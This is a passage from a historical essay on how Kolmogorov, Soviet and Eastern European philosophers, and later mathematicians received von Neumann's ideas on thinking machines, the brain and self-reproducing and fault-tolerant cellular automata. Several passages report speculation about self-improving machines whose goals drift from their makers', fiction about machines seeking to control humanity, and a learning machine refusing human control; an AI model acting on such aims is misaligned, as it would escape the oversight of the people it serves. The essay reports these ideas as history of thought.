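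He also complained that cyberneticists ignored what older sciences had already learned. At a meeting in the Moscow House of Writers, one speaker had proposed moving medical training to engineering colleges and mathematics faculties, arguing that the important processes in the body are cyclic and described by differential equations. Researchers had concentrated on two extremes, the conditioned reflex and formal logic, and had hardly studied the wide range of behaviour between them.

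The fifth thesis was meant to reassure people that understanding or modelling how the brain produces human creative achievements would not reduce their value and beauty. Some people found it degrading or frightening to think of a person as a finite system that could be encoded and sent by telegraph. Kolmogorov attributed these feelings to half-knowledge. He wanted people to replace their "silly and senseless fear" of imitation by automata with satisfaction that human beings, who not long ago had found simple arithmetic lofty and incomprehensible, could make such complex and beautiful things.

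### How the lecture got into print

The university duplicated Kolmogorov's abstract before he spoke. A list of his writings on math.ru, a Russian mathematics website, dates the abstract 1 March 1961. His assistant Natalya Rychkova then wrote a popular version for *Tekhnika–molodezhi* ("Technology for the Young"), a mass-circulation magazine. Before the article appeared, Berg sent Kolmogorov an enquiry. The text of the enquiry is not available, but Kolmogorov's reply shows that someone was uneasy about the article.

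Kolmogorov told Berg that he expected great disputes, and that the unease came from his own theses, not from any defect in Rychkova's account. He found nothing "criminal" in her account, though he thought the editors' changes had slightly vulgarised a few details. He intended to defend the theses in a more serious publication but needed time to write it. In the meantime, he and the magazine had agreed that the editors would listen to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, if Keldysh found it quite inadmissible for a popular account to appear first. Kolmogorov added that he would not understand the reasons for such an objection. The article still came out in October and November.

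He sent a copy of the letter to Aleksei Lyapunov, Berg's deputy on the council and one of the country's most active cyberneticists. In the covering note he wondered whether he should have included the fourth thesis, the warning against exaggeration, in this answer. He explained that he had written it for discussion among cyberneticists and hoped Berg would treat it wisely. He evidently saw a risk in admitting the field's weaknesses to an official who was under pressure over it. Only a few years earlier, Soviet philosophers had attacked cybernetics as a pseudoscience.

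The lecture then went through several versions, which matter for anyone trying to find out what Kolmogorov had read:

| Date | Version |
|---|---|
| March 1961 | Kolmogorov's own abstract, duplicated at the university |
| October and November 1961 | Rychkova's popular version, with a preface by Kolmogorov containing the five theses |
| 1962 | English translation of the abstract for the US government; Czech translation in a book on machines and thought |
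| 1964 | Kolmogorov's related paper "Life and Thinking as Special Forms of the Existence of Matter" |
| 1968 | Popular version again, in the collection that Berg co-edited |

In the preface, dated 25 August 1961, Kolmogorov approved Rychkova's account as correct in all essentials but warned that some of the wording, and therefore some of the nuance, was hers. Even the lecture's best-known phrase, "Materialism is wonderful!", may not be his, since it was a subheading that he credited to the magazine's editors.

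### Objections from philosophers and engineers

Although Berg was the most powerful patron of Soviet cybernetics, he disagreed with Kolmogorov about thinking machines. The commentary quotes him as writing in 1962 that machines "do not think and never will", because only the combinations of living nerve cells that form the human brain can do so. Berg thus made thinking depend on a particular material, which contradicts Kolmogorov's first premise. If thinking requires living nerve cells, no conversation with a machine could show that it thinks. But Berg's statement gives no reason why nerve cells can do something that no other arrangement of matter can.

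Arnošt Kolman, the philosopher who had explained cybernetics to Soviet readers in 1955, replied to Kolmogorov under the heading "Machine cannot live, and mold cannot think!", printed directly after the lecture in the 1968 collection. He accused his opponents of repeating the mistake of Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the eighteenth-century French materialist who wrote *Man a Machine*. La Mettrie had recognised only differences of degree between living and non-living matter. Kolman said that, according to Marx and Engels, non-living matter becomes living through an abrupt change, and living things then follow their own biological laws as well as those of physics and chemistry.

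Kolmogorov could have accepted most of this. His third premise applied the same Marxist doctrine to machines, holding that a large enough quantity of simple elements can produce new qualities. Kolman needed to show that electronic parts cannot produce such qualities, and the doctrine alone does not specify which materials can.

Kolman admitted some truth in the complaint that Engels's definition of life was too narrow, and agreed that chemistry cannot define life. He thought the definition should rest on functions: taking in and breaking down substances, growth, self-reproduction and, above all, regulating the exchange of matter and energy with the environment. He expected cybernetic devices to model these functions, possibly quite soon, but insisted that they would still not be living machines. This is hard to reconcile with a definition by function. Kolman is right that a machine does not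 live if it only simulates the exchange of matter and energy, as a computer program might. But a machine that really takes in material, grows and makes copies of itself satisfies the definition he had just given.

His better argument was that even if machines could reproduce and improve themselves, they would have these abilities only because a designer had put them there. He wrote that human beings came from natural evolution and machines from social labour, and that automata would always remain derivatives of man, who "will always stand near the cradle". In support, he cited a 1950s encyclopaedia article in which Kolmogorov himself had written that even the most complex machines only carry out auxiliary operations for purposes that people have set.

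Kolmogorov had written in this way before. In his 1959 preface to the Russian translation of Ashby's introduction to cybernetics, which Pospelov and Fet reprint, he described the purposeful work of machines as having no independence, a mere technical appendage to human purposes. This need not be a contradiction if he meant the machines that existed then. Kolman's point about origins does not hold for every later generation of machines. A designer may build the first machine, but once copies vary and some survive better than others, selection can give the descendants features that the designer did not foresee.

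Berg and colleagues make a different case in their foreword, treating thought as a social activity. Consciousness is a function of the human brain, they write, but the brain is a product of the working life of society as well as of natural evolution. Language arose because people working together had to exchange information. On this view, nobody can think outside society, and it is meaningless to speak of intelligence outside it. An electronic device on a laboratory bench would therefore not be thinking, whatever it printed.

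This objection is more serious than Berg's remark about nerve cells because it gives a reason why copying the brain's circuits might not be enough. But it does not show that a machine could never take part in social life. Kolmogorov's test for thought was a conversation about science or literature, which is a social activity and requires a shared culture. The objection also does not apply to his first question, because a machine does not need a society to build another machine, just as a bacterium does not need one to divide.

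The foreword mentions self-reproduction only briefly. Berg and colleagues call machines that reproduce themselves, or make more modern versions of themselves, an "almost fantastic case", and say that even these would be carrying out a human design. They would prefer not to use the word "machine" for artificial organisms with some mental life, if science one day grew them. Here their disagreement with Kolmogorov is partly about that word, since he had argued only that people could create such beings.

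Two specialists in machinery, Ivan Artobolevsky and Aron Kobrinsky, replied to Kolmogorov in *Tekhnika–molodezhi* in February 1962. Ladislav Tondl, a Prague philosopher of science, reported their argument to Czech readers in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* ("On the Discussion about the Prospects of Cybernetics", 1963). They accepted that automata would solve more and more mental tasks, but argued that they would do so less and less as humans do. As people built more of their own abilities into automata, they would see the differences more exactly, and those differences would prove more important. To illustrate this, Tondl noted that a stone hammer resembles a fist much more than a steam hammer does, and that early aeroplanes imitated birds more than jets do.

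Tondl thought the two sides were discussing different things. Kolmogorov was speaking about functions, while Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky were speaking about the material and the process that carry them out. Doctors say that an artificial kidney has the same properties as a natural one because it can take over the kidney's work during an operation with little risk, not because it looks the same or has the same structure. Tondl applied the distinction to reproduction. Someone who asks whether machines can reproduce may mean only the final result or the whole underlying process. A machine that ends up with a copy of itself reproduces in the first sense, even if its assembly barely resembles cell division.

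He did not fully side with Kolmogorov. He left open whether one can always define a property by function alone, and he doubted that scientists would eventually find exact definitions for words such as "will" and "emotion". He thought they might abandon some of these words, as they had abandoned "phlogiston", the name for a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

### Had they read von Neumann on self-reproduction?

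Kolmogorov almost certainly had access to a copy of the Hixon lecture. In the popular version he refers to Turing's "book" *Can a Machine Think?* and contrasts its question with his own. That was the title of the 1960 Moscow volume, which also contained von Neumann's lecture.

Yet he does not name von Neumann there. He names Turing, Engels, the physiologist Ivan Pavlov and the fiction writers Stanisław Lem and Ivan Yefremov. Engels is the only thinker named in the five theses. Taylor and Dorin quote from the English translation of the abstract and discuss von Neumann at length in the same chapter, but they report no reference to him in the abstract. The abstract is better evidence than the magazine article, since Rychkova could have dropped a name from the article to make it easier to read.

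The content of the lecture does not suggest von Neumann's influence either. Kolmogorov describes no constructor and no description used twice, and he never raises the problem of degeneration, which any reader of the Hixon lecture would have met. Both men mention crystals, but crystals are an obvious example for anyone wondering where reproduction begins. Von Neumann wanted to exclude them from interesting self-reproduction, whereas Kolmogorov presented them as an intermediate form.

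The sources he did acknowledge are enough to explain his first question. In the 1959 preface to Ashby, he credited Darwin with explaining how organisms came to have a purposeful structure and the complex apparatus that passes it on to their descendants. He noted that students of heredity were borrowing ideas about coding from communications engineering, and he credited Norbert Wiener with joining such fields into a single science. An undated outline among his papers, for a work on the foundations of cybernetics, is similar. It has a heading for reproduction and the chemical basis of life, lists "variation and selection (Darwin)" as the first way in which systems improve, and ends with artificial living beings. Darwin and Wiener were common sources that von Neumann also knew.

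The Hixon lecture may still have prompted the question, since the timing allows it. But Kolmogorov told Berg that his ideas were apparently not new and that many people in the country shared them. He claimed no discovery and gave no source, as people do when they write about ideas already in general circulation. The evidence shows that he had access to von Neumann's scheme, but not that he took anything from it.

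When others in these circles named von Neumann, they usually cited his work on reliability instead. In a late-1950s paper on the tasks of computer engineering, Viktor Glushkov, who led computer research in Kiev, cited von Neumann's work on probabilistic logic and its use in making machines more reliable. Tondl named him alongside Shannon on how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. This is probably because von Neumann's paper on the subject, in the *Avtomaty* volume that Tondl cites, came out in Russian four years before the Hixon lecture did.

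Tondl's bibliography also contains the 1960 volume, under Turing's name, so he had the book with the Hixon lecture in it. He listed reproduction among the things people ask about machines but did not connect it with the lecture. Kopřiva had made that connection in the same journal a year earlier. Clearly a reader could use the volume and take nothing from von Neumann's half of it. In his note, Kolmogorov asked for Lyapunov's opinion on the warning against exaggeration but did not mention reproduction, so we cannot tell from it what Lyapunov knew or thought about von Neumann's machine.

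### A possibility, but hardly a danger

Kolmogorov was dismissing a fear for human dignity. People disliked the thought that science might explain them completely, or that a machine might do what they do. He did not discuss whether self-improving machines could harm anyone, though the problem follows from his own premises. If machines reproduce, selection improves them, and their goals change as they evolve, nothing guarantees that the later goals will suit the people who built the first machine. Moore had seen a simpler version of the problem in 1956, when he advised that artificial plants should copy themselves exactly.

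Kolmogorov recommended Lem's story "The Friend", about a machine that wants to control humanity, as interesting and witty. But he cited it as an example of how fiction was treating new forms of life, and complained that novelists had too little imagination about what such beings might look like. By then Anatoly Dneprov had also published a story about self-copying machines that escape control. Berg and colleagues mention in passing that some people were discussing the displacement of humans by machines, but they present this as a sign of how far speculation had gone, not as something to prepare for.

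Each side had a reason not to worry about machines with aims of their own. Kolman thought they could not arise, because machines could have only the purposes people gave them. Kolmogorov thought they could, and looked forward to them as a human achievement. Nobody in these exchanges argued that such machines were possible but might be dangerous.

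## The comparison of computer and brain and its readers in Eastern Europe

Soviet readers had had *The Computer and the Brain*, von Neumann's comparison of nerve cells with computer parts, for two years when Berg wrote in 1962 that only living nerve cells can think. Von Neumann wrote it for lectures he was to give at Yale in the spring of 1956, but he fell ill with bone cancer in 1955 and never finished the manuscript. In her preface, which MacTutor reprints, his widow Klara recalled that he and his co-workers had tried to imitate some operations of the living brain when they designed their Princeton computer.

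### Nerve cells and vacuum tubes

A nerve cell, or neuron, sends out a pulse when it receives enough stimulation. The pulse sets off the next cell within a few ten-thousandths of a second, but a cell needs about fifteen thousandths of a second to recover before it can respond normally again. Von Neumann used the longer time because his figures for vacuum tubes and transistors also included full recovery. He estimated the size and energy use of a neuron by dividing the brain's volume of about a litre and its consumption of about 10 watts by roughly 10<sup>10</sup> neurons.

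| | Neuron | Electronic component of the mid-1950s | Which is ahead, by von Neumann's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between responses | about 10<sup>-2</sup> second | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> second | Component, by 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>5</sup> |
| Volume | 10<sup>-7</sup> cubic centimetre | 10 to 100 cubic centimetres | Neuron, by 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Power | 10<sup>-9</sup> watt | 5 to 10 watts for a tube, 0.1 watt for a transistor | Neuron, by 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> |

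Von Neumann weighed the neurons' smaller size against their slower speed and concluded that they perform about 10,000 times as many actions as electronic parts of the same total volume in the same time. He also concluded that a system with many slow parts will tend to do many things at once, while a system with fewer, faster parts will tend to do them one after another. He warned that this difference makes the figure of 10,000 too simple, because some steps need the results of earlier ones and cannot run at the same time, and a machine that works in sequence needs more memory to hold its intermediate results.

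Von Neumann expected the reaction times of computer components to fall to between 10<sup>-8</sup> and 10<sup>-9</sup> second within a decade. He did not predict that machines would overtake people or escape their control, and neither did Ulam in his June 1958 review of the book, one of several that MacTutor excerpts. Ulam thought future machines might manage "a modicum of genuine learning", and he wanted a closer connection between the machine and its user.

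### A system that only looks digital

A digital machine represents numbers by separate marks, such as the presence or absence of a pulse, while an analogue machine uses a physical quantity, such as the strength of a current or the angle of a disk. The nervous system looks digital because a neuron either fires or does not. A neuron that fires only when two pulses arrive together performs the logical operation "and", and one that fires when either arrives performs "or".

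Von Neumann called this picture true only at first sight. A neuron may have hundreds of contacts with other cells, and its response may depend on how many of them are active, which ones, and where they lie. Pulses that arrive slightly apart can still add up. A cell that has only partly recovered will respond to a stronger stimulus than usual. Some fibres of the optic nerve respond to a change from light to dark, or from dark to light, rather than to a particular brightness. He thought these complications might have no function, or might make the brain a mixed system, mainly digital but partly analogue. If the contacts are the real working units, the number of units in the brain rises by a factor of 10 to 100.

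He was even less sure about memory. He argued that the nervous system must have a large memory, because no computer had ever worked without one, but nobody knew where it was. He compared this ignorance to that of the Greeks, who suspected the mind was in the diaphragm.

### Low precision and an unknown language

The most original part of the book concerns accuracy. The mathematician Abraham Taub, in a review that MacTutor quotes, explained that a computer solves a problem through a very long series of arithmetical steps, and later steps can amplify an early error. The machine therefore has to carry numbers to many digits. The nervous system works with low precision but does exceedingly complicated work very reliably.

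Von Neumann inferred that the brain cannot work through such long chains of arithmetic and must represent things in another way. He conjectured that its signals are statistical and that correlations between them carry part of the meaning. Such a system can tolerate faults because one missing pulse hardly changes an average, whereas one wrong leading digit ruins a number. The mathematics people write down would then be a secondary language, built on a primary one that the nervous system uses. This view fits the fact that people can do long exact calculations, but slowly and usually on paper.

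The argument gives a reason to think that the brain does not calculate as a computer does, but von Neumann left open how it does calculate. Western reviewers disagreed about how useful the comparison was. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found the differences between brains and computers much more impressive than the similarities, and doubted that detailed comparisons did much good. The physicist Eduardo Caianiello expected von Neumann's remark that existing logic and mathematics are historical accidents, like Greek or Sanskrit, to become more significant with the years.

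### Budapest, 1961: the analogy without von Neumann

Marxist philosophers feared that comparing the brain to a computer would reduce the mind to a machine. Svetlana Benedikt made a careful version of this objection in *A kibernetika néhány filozófiai problémájáról* ("On Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics"), published in the Hungarian philosophical journal *Magyar Filozófiai Szemle* in 1961. She wrote a long section on the computer and the human brain but never named von Neumann.

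Her footnotes show that she worked largely from Moscow editions, as Kopřiva did in Prague. She cited two books by Wiener in Russian, and an article by Ashby from *Avtomaty*, the 1956 volume that also contained von Neumann's paper on unreliable parts. Wiener had also lectured in Budapest, and she reported his remark there that a machine had beaten its own master at draughts. Nothing in her article suggests that von Neumann's work for the United States Atomic Energy Commission made him awkward to cite, though it might have. A Hungarian trade union praised him in print two years later.

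Benedikt accepted a good deal of the analogy. Neurons and computer elements both have two states and change state only when the incoming pulses pass a threshold. But she added that a neuron returns to rest by itself, so only one of its states is stable, while a computer element can stay in either. She thought that many of the existing differences were temporary, and that nobody could yet justifiably claim that a machine would never perform some particular function of the brain. She also welcomed such models as a blow to the religious belief that mental processes have a supernatural origin.

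But she argued that technical progress could never remove one difference. In Marxist theory the mind "reflects" the material world, and higher forms of matter reflect it more fully than lower ones. A machine without a programme reflects its surroundings only physically, as its elements change state. With a programme it can reflect them much more fully, as when a computer spends months monitoring a smelting furnace and its crew and then runs the furnace by itself. Even so, the machine responds only to what its basic programme covers. Matter has infinitely many properties, so nobody can write a programme that covers them all. A person also knows only part of the world, but that part has no fixed boundary.

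Benedikt's argument is weakest where it compares a finished programme with an open-ended mind. Her own furnace computer ends up with a control programme that its programmers did not know in advance, so what such a machine can learn is not limited simply by what somebody wrote down at the start. She could reply that people still chose its task and instruments, but she would then have to show that a machine can never extend these, which she assumed without proof.

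She made the same assumption when she rejected predictions of machine rule. The British writer P. E. Cleator had imagined a learning machine that starts with all human knowledge and uses it to make its own structure more complex, until it becomes conscious and no longer tolerates human control. Benedikt answered that learning makes a machine better at its task but cannot give it a different one. She wrote that someone could build a machine that turned against humanity, but that it could not do so against its designer's will. She added in brackets, "assuming that there are no errors in the programme", but did not pursue this large exception. She then said that prophecies of machine rule served to distract workers in capitalist countries from communism.

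Her objection to reducing the mind to a machine would have applied only partly to von Neumann. He treated the nervous system as a kind of automaton and looked only at its logical and statistical side, but his main conclusion was that the brain works on principles unlike those of existing computers. She also accepted as established that neurons are all-or-nothing, whereas he considered this a simplification that might leave out something essential.

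### Prague, 1963: what people can do

Tondl did not cite *The Computer and the Brain* and named von Neumann only in connection with reliability. But he discussed two of the book's main topics, the number of components and their reliability, as possible reasons why machines could never match people.

Tondl did not think that number was a barrier in principle, although he agreed that no existing device came near the 10<sup>10</sup> neurons of the cerebral cortex. He worried more about reliability, which he defined as the probability that a system will perform a required function for a given time. One can calculate this from the reliability of the parts, or treat the system as a closed box and see how it copes with varied situations. By the first method, electronic parts compared badly with neurons, and the more parts a machine has, the sooner one of them fails. The second method showed the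 brain's astonishing adaptability. But brains also fail, through illness or when a problem is too hard, so he saw a difference of degree and no fixed limit for machines.

Tondl also criticised an argument very like Benedikt's in a Soviet book by Rovensky, Uyomov and Uyomova that had just appeared in Czech. They held that nobody could model the whole brain because it has infinitely many properties. Tondl answered that every material thing has infinitely many properties in this sense, but that the number is finite if one asks only how a brain performs certain functions or responds to certain situations. He added that Engels had called human thought unlimited only on the assumption that humanity develops for ever, whereas any actual person or period has limits. He thought that comparing a limited machine with an unlimited human being was as unscientific as putting the Earth at the centre of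 the universe.

Benedikt had used the Marxist idea of reflection to separate people from machines, but Tondl wanted to use it to place them on one scale. Lenin had suggested that all matter has some capacity for reflection, in varying degrees, and Tondl hoped that information theory could make this vague idea exact.

Tondl came closest to von Neumann's conclusion when he asked why it is hard to answer whether machines can think. He wrote that engineers know what a computer does because they know its logical elements and how to combine them. It is harder to find out what people do when they think. Von Neumann had reached a similar conclusion by considering arithmetic and reliability, but Tondl did not need him to reach it, because anyone who tried to define thinking precisely enough to build it would meet the same difficulty.

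In Czechoslovakia, Kopřiva is therefore the clearer case of a reader, since he cited the book's Russian edition in his survey. The 1960 translation shows that Soviet editors thought the book worth printing, but not how people read it. There is too little evidence to say how the book was received in Poland. Polish and Soviet journals may well have reviewed it, but only a search of their review pages could show whether they did.

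### "Father" of the thinking machines

Von Neumann's name reached a wide public in Hungary before his book *The Computer and the Brain* did. A year before the Hungarian edition appeared, Szelezsán (1963) wrote a booklet for the metalworkers' union titled *A gondolkodás, szellemi tevékenység, az információfeldolgozás gépesítése* ("Mechanising Thought, Mental Activity and Information Processing"). He told workers that people regarded the Hungarian-born American scientist John von Neumann as the "father" of thinking machines. He did not mention the book or describe von Neumann's views on the brain.

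One of Szelezsán's calculations resembles von Neumann's, but the resemblance is not enough to show that he had read the book. He assumed that the brain has 10 billion neurons and a volume of about a litre, and estimated that a machine with as many memory elements would fill nearly 100,000 cubic metres. That is about 10 cubic centimetres per element, the lower of von Neumann's two figures, but an engineer could get this number by measuring a computer. Szelezsán also assumed that each neuron stores one binary digit, while von Neumann had insisted that nobody knew how the brain stores anything.

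In the booklet, Szelezsán was cheerful about machines but worried about how people would use them. He was sure that machines would never set their own goals, and he compared them to domestic animals, which can be stronger than their owners and still serve them. But he noted that the first computer had worked on military problems, and that computers and atomic energy together could now wipe out whole peoples. Von Neumann had worked on both technologies, but Szelezsán connected him only with the computer.

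Hungary's computer society also associated von Neumann with the computer when it took his name in 1968. Gábor Képes, in *Idézhető és idézendő Neumann János* ("The Quotable John von Neumann, Who Should Be Quoted"), observes that people call him the inventor of the computer only in his native country. Képes thinks the label is wrong because von Neumann was more someone who put subjects in order and founded new ones than an inventor.

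Hungarian readers could find von Neumann's name more easily than his writings. The 1964 edition of *The Computer and the Brain* gave them his comparison, but we cannot tell from its publication alone what they made of it. Gábor Etesi, in *A haladás ellen nincs orvosság* ("There Is No Remedy for Progress", 2024), calls the 1965 selection of von Neumann's writings far from comprehensive. He finds it incomprehensible that the publisher Gondolat left von Neumann out of its long series of popular essays by famous scientists. Gondolat did publish a selection of Wiener's writings in 1974, including his book on the dangers of automation.

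"Can We Survive Technology?", von Neumann's 1955 essay on the dangers of technical progress, had appeared in a Hungarian book by 2003. In the enlarged 2023 edition, Ropolyi describes it as one of the most widely read of von Neumann's writings in recent times. He gives no figures, but he reports that several reprints of the 2003 volume sold out. The 2023 edition has about 180 pages on computers and automata and about thirty on technology and society. Ropolyi restored to the technology part the 1946 statement on atomic energy, in which von Neumann warned against government control of science and asked the United States Senate to leave scientists free to choose and publish their basic research.

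For decades, Hungarian commemoration mainly spread von Neumann's fame as a computer pioneer. His warnings became more visible in this century, and the 2023 anniversary of his birth gave them some prominence. The computer society published a bilingual album of quotations by and about him, with chapters on the bomb and on weather and climate as well as on computers. It printed a limited number of copies and did not sell them in bookshops. For the album, his daughter, the economist Marina von Neumann Whitman, described her father as deeply cynical and pessimistic. Képes was taken aback and preferred to call him a "realist optimist".

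Képes and Etesi both think the essay has become more timely, and connect it with the environment. Képes mentions the ecological crisis and climate anxiety. Etesi adds overpopulation, and argues that later writers have shifted from von Neumann's emphasis on unavoidable causes to the responsibility of companies and consumers. He writes about falsified car-emissions data, plastic waste and needless travel. Neither connects the essay with von Neumann's self-reproducing machines.

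## Self-reproduction as a mathematical problem abroad

A few specialists outside the English-speaking world took up von Neumann's theory as mathematics. They wrote for technical journals and usually included bibliographies, so his influence on them is often easier to establish than his influence on Kolmogorov. Von Neumann had left open how complicated a reproducing machine must be and whether its descendants can improve. He had also studied how a machine can keep working when its parts fail, but his solution did not suit a cellular grid.

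### Soviet results on universal automata

Kolmogorov had a small part in this work. In 1964, three years after his lecture on automata and life, he presented a paper from Novosibirsk to the Academy of Sciences, Barzdiņš's *Universality problems in the theory of growing automata* (1964). A growing automaton adds parts to itself as it runs. Burks had used "growing automata" in the title of a 1960 paper, and the shared phrase makes a link with von Neumann's circle plausible but doesn't establish one.

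The mathematician Yuri Ofman described a universal automaton in *Simulation of a Self-Reproducing System on a Universal Automaton* (1966), which the journal received in July 1965. The automaton has n log² n consecutive stages and can simulate any self-reproducing automaton with at most n stages.

Log² n means the square of the logarithm of n. Ofman's abstract does not give the base, but base 2 is the usual choice in work on automata. For n = 1,024, the base-2 logarithm is 10 and its square is 100, so the universal automaton needs 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 stages. For n = 1,048,576, the logarithm is 20, and the universal automaton needs about 419 million stages. The simulated machine is 1,024 times larger, but the number of universal-automaton stages needed for each of its stages rises only from 100 to 400. Using base 10 would divide both totals by about 11 without changing how they grow.

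Von Neumann asked what a machine needs to build another machine. Ofman asked how large a general-purpose machine must be to imitate one that does this, a question closer to Turing's than to von Neumann's. A year earlier he had published a longer paper, *A universal automaton* (1965), whose title does not mention reproduction. Self-reproducing systems may therefore have interested him mainly as a demanding case for a general result about simulation. The problem of self-reproduction was von Neumann's, and his Hixon lecture had been available in Russian for five years, but Ofman names no predecessor in the abstract.

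### Prague, 1968: what counts as reproduction

Zdeněk Wünsch, who reviewed Burks's edition in *Kybernetika*, also wrote a long survey for the journal, *Reprodukující se automaty* ("Self-Reproducing Automata", 1968), which opens by crediting von Neumann with formulating the problem. Its 25-entry bibliography includes the Hixon lecture and the 1966 book in English. It lists no Soviet work, not even Ofman's paper, although Kopřiva had relied heavily on Russian editions six years earlier.

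Wünsch gave two definitions of self-reproduction. In the wider sense, an automaton A reproduces if, under certain conditions, it produces an automaton B that has broadly the same structure and complexity and can produce another automaton under similar conditions. In the narrower sense, which fits the cellular grid, A produces a copy A′ if one can slide the pattern A across the plane until it coincides with A′, and the two patterns share no cells.

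The narrower definition is exact but includes trivial cases, since some simple rules copy any pattern without a machine building the copy. Von Neumann excluded these cases by requiring the reproducing machine to be a universal constructor. Wünsch thought this requirement was debatable, at least for real automata.

Wünsch drew on the American computer scientist James Thatcher to make the word "construct" as exact as "compute". A Turing machine needs only a few commands: move the tape head left or right, write 1 or 0, jump conditionally to another command, and stop. Thatcher's version adds commands that move a second head around a two-dimensional space, put a cell there into a chosen state, and send a starting signal. He proved that a program in this extended language can carry out any effective procedure for turning numbers into automata, which makes construction a branch of the theory of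 computation.

### The same problem with different parts

Wünsch compared two later constructions that solved von Neumann's problem with very different parts. The computer scientist Edgar Codd used cells with 8 states instead of von Neumann's 29. In Codd's grid, states 0 and 1 form patterns that don't change when left alone, so they can form both the description tape and the unfinished body of the offspring. The parent first lays out the offspring in these two states. A signal then runs along each path and surrounds it with a sheath of 2s, and further signals place 3s in the sheath, where they act as switches.

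Michael Arbib took the opposite approach and made each cell a small computer with room for 22 instructions. Cells can lock together and move as a chain. Each cell has 2<sup>279</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>84</sup>. Because the cells are so powerful, the plan of the whole machine is very simple.

Codd's machine has simple cells but needs about 100 million of them, according to Sipper's *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* (1998), compared with estimates of 50,000 to 200,000 for von Neumann's. Size does not depend only on the number of states per cell, however, because Devore's simplification of Codd's system a few years later needed about 100,000 cells.

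These figures make von Neumann's complexity threshold harder to interpret, because his guess of "millions" of parts means little until someone specifies what a part can do. Wünsch concluded that the minimum evidently depends on the parts and on the rules of the space they occupy. Near the end of his article, he asked which solution lies exactly at the limit of minimal complexity and what minimal complexity precisely means, but he had no answer to either question.

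Wünsch also reported a result by the logician John Myhill, who set out axioms for reproduction and used the theory of computable functions to show that a finite program can allow unlimited improvement over successive generations without random mutations. This removes one gap in von Neumann's account, in which a better tape had to come from luck or an engineer. But Wünsch pointed out that Myhill's axioms give no method for building such a machine from particular parts.

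### Automata and organisms

Wünsch considered von Neumann's problem basically solved, but thought the reproduction of organisms was still an open problem in many respects. He questioned how far solving the first could help with the second. He wrote that comparing the description tape with nucleic acids was plausible but debatable.

In the designs of von Neumann and his successors, the parent builds an inactive body and switches it on at the end, because an active half-built machine might interfere with its own construction. An organism, by contrast, is active throughout its growth. Wünsch suggested looking for reproduction in spaces that allow few resting states, where a builder could not rely on unfinished parts to stay inactive.

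The biologist Robert Rosen argued in 1959 that the idea of a self-reproducing automaton hides a logical paradox. Wünsch answered that the tape is more like a set of directions that a given automaton can use in a given universe than a complete description of the machine. It leaves out the properties of the grid's cells because they are already there. This is a good answer for the grid, and it applies at least as well to a living cell, whose DNA does not have to describe chemistry.

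Like von Neumann's model, the later models do not explain how the first automaton's complexity arose, because somebody puts that automaton into the grid. Wünsch thought nobody could yet rule out that the evolution of automata was closely tied to this unexplained origin and to the properties a universe needs for complexity to arise in it.

### Machines that make mistakes

Von Neumann's cellular machine works only if every cell follows its rule without fail. He had studied faulty parts separately, in his *Avtomaty* paper on reliability. Gács (2023) explains in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* that von Neumann replaced each wire in a circuit with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same signal, then inserted small "restoring organs" that reduce the share of wrong signals in a bundle. This method turns a circuit of N perfect components into one of roughly N log N imperfect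 ones.

Péter Gács, a Hungarian-born mathematician and computer scientist who later worked in Boston, saw two difficulties with applying this solution to a grid. In *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (1986), he noted that von Neumann's circuits need long, intricate connections, and that von Neumann had to assume that errors could not affect the pattern of connections. In a grid, each cell communicates only with its neighbours, and any larger organisation exists in the states of the cells, where errors can destroy it.

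Mathematicians in Moscow had been studying noisy grids since the early 1960s. Gács describes a group around Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro in Israel Gelfand's laboratory at Moscow State University, where the political thaw had opened up theoretical biology and cybernetics. They mainly asked whether a grid with random errors eventually loses all information about its starting state. Suppose all cells start as 0, or all as 1, and each cell occasionally fails to follow its rule. If an observer can still tell much later whether the cells started as 0 or 1, the grid has stored one bit of information.

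Olga Stavskaya's computer experiments suggested an early example. Each "sick" cell infects its left neighbour, and any cell may recover by chance. M. A. Shnirman and Andrei Toom each proved in 1968 that sickness persists for ever in an infinite row if the chance of recovery is low enough. But the noise is only partial, because a healthy cell with a healthy right-hand neighbour can never fall sick.

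Toom then found two-dimensional grids that keep their stored bit even when any cell can make any error. In the best-known one, each cell takes the majority state among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. If errors create a patch of 1s in a plane of 0s, the patch can be enclosed in a right-angled triangle. Without further errors, the triangle's two shorter sides lose one cell at each step until the patch is gone. Rare new errors slow this down but do not stop it. A majority vote among the cell and all four neighbours works worse, because a square patch does not shrink even without noise, and a large patch grows if the errors favour 1s.

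It is less certain that the Moscow group's question came from von Neumann. Later researchers in the field say it did. Levin (2006), for example, begins *Self-stabilization of Circular Arrays of Automata* with von Neumann's circuits and moves directly to Toom. But the title of Toom's 1968 paper includes "uniform nets of formal neurons", which suggests the influence of McCulloch and Pitts's model of nerve cells. Soviet readers could find their paper and von Neumann's in the same 1956 volume, so McCulloch and Pitts may have been a common source. There is no such doubt about Gács, who presented his construction as an answer to the weakness in von Neumann's.

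### The Gács–Kurdyumov–Levin rule

A single row of cells has no triangle to shrink, and the obvious rule, in which each cell takes the majority state among itself and its two neighbours, fails. Any block of two or more wrong cells can survive, and new errors keep adding blocks. Gács estimated that the row loses its memory after about 1/p² steps, where p is the chance that a cell errs in a given step. If a cell errs once in a thousand steps, that is about a million steps.

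*One-Dimensional Uniform Arrays That Wash Out Finite Islands*, by Gach, Kurdyumov and Levin (1978), gave a better rule. "Gach" is the Russian journal's spelling of Gács. A cell in state 0 becomes 1 only if the first and third cells to its left are both 1. A cell in state 1 becomes 0 only if the first and third cells to its right are both 0. All cells update at once.

The following row starts with four wrong cells, and every cell beyond the ten shown is 0:

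| Step | Cells 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

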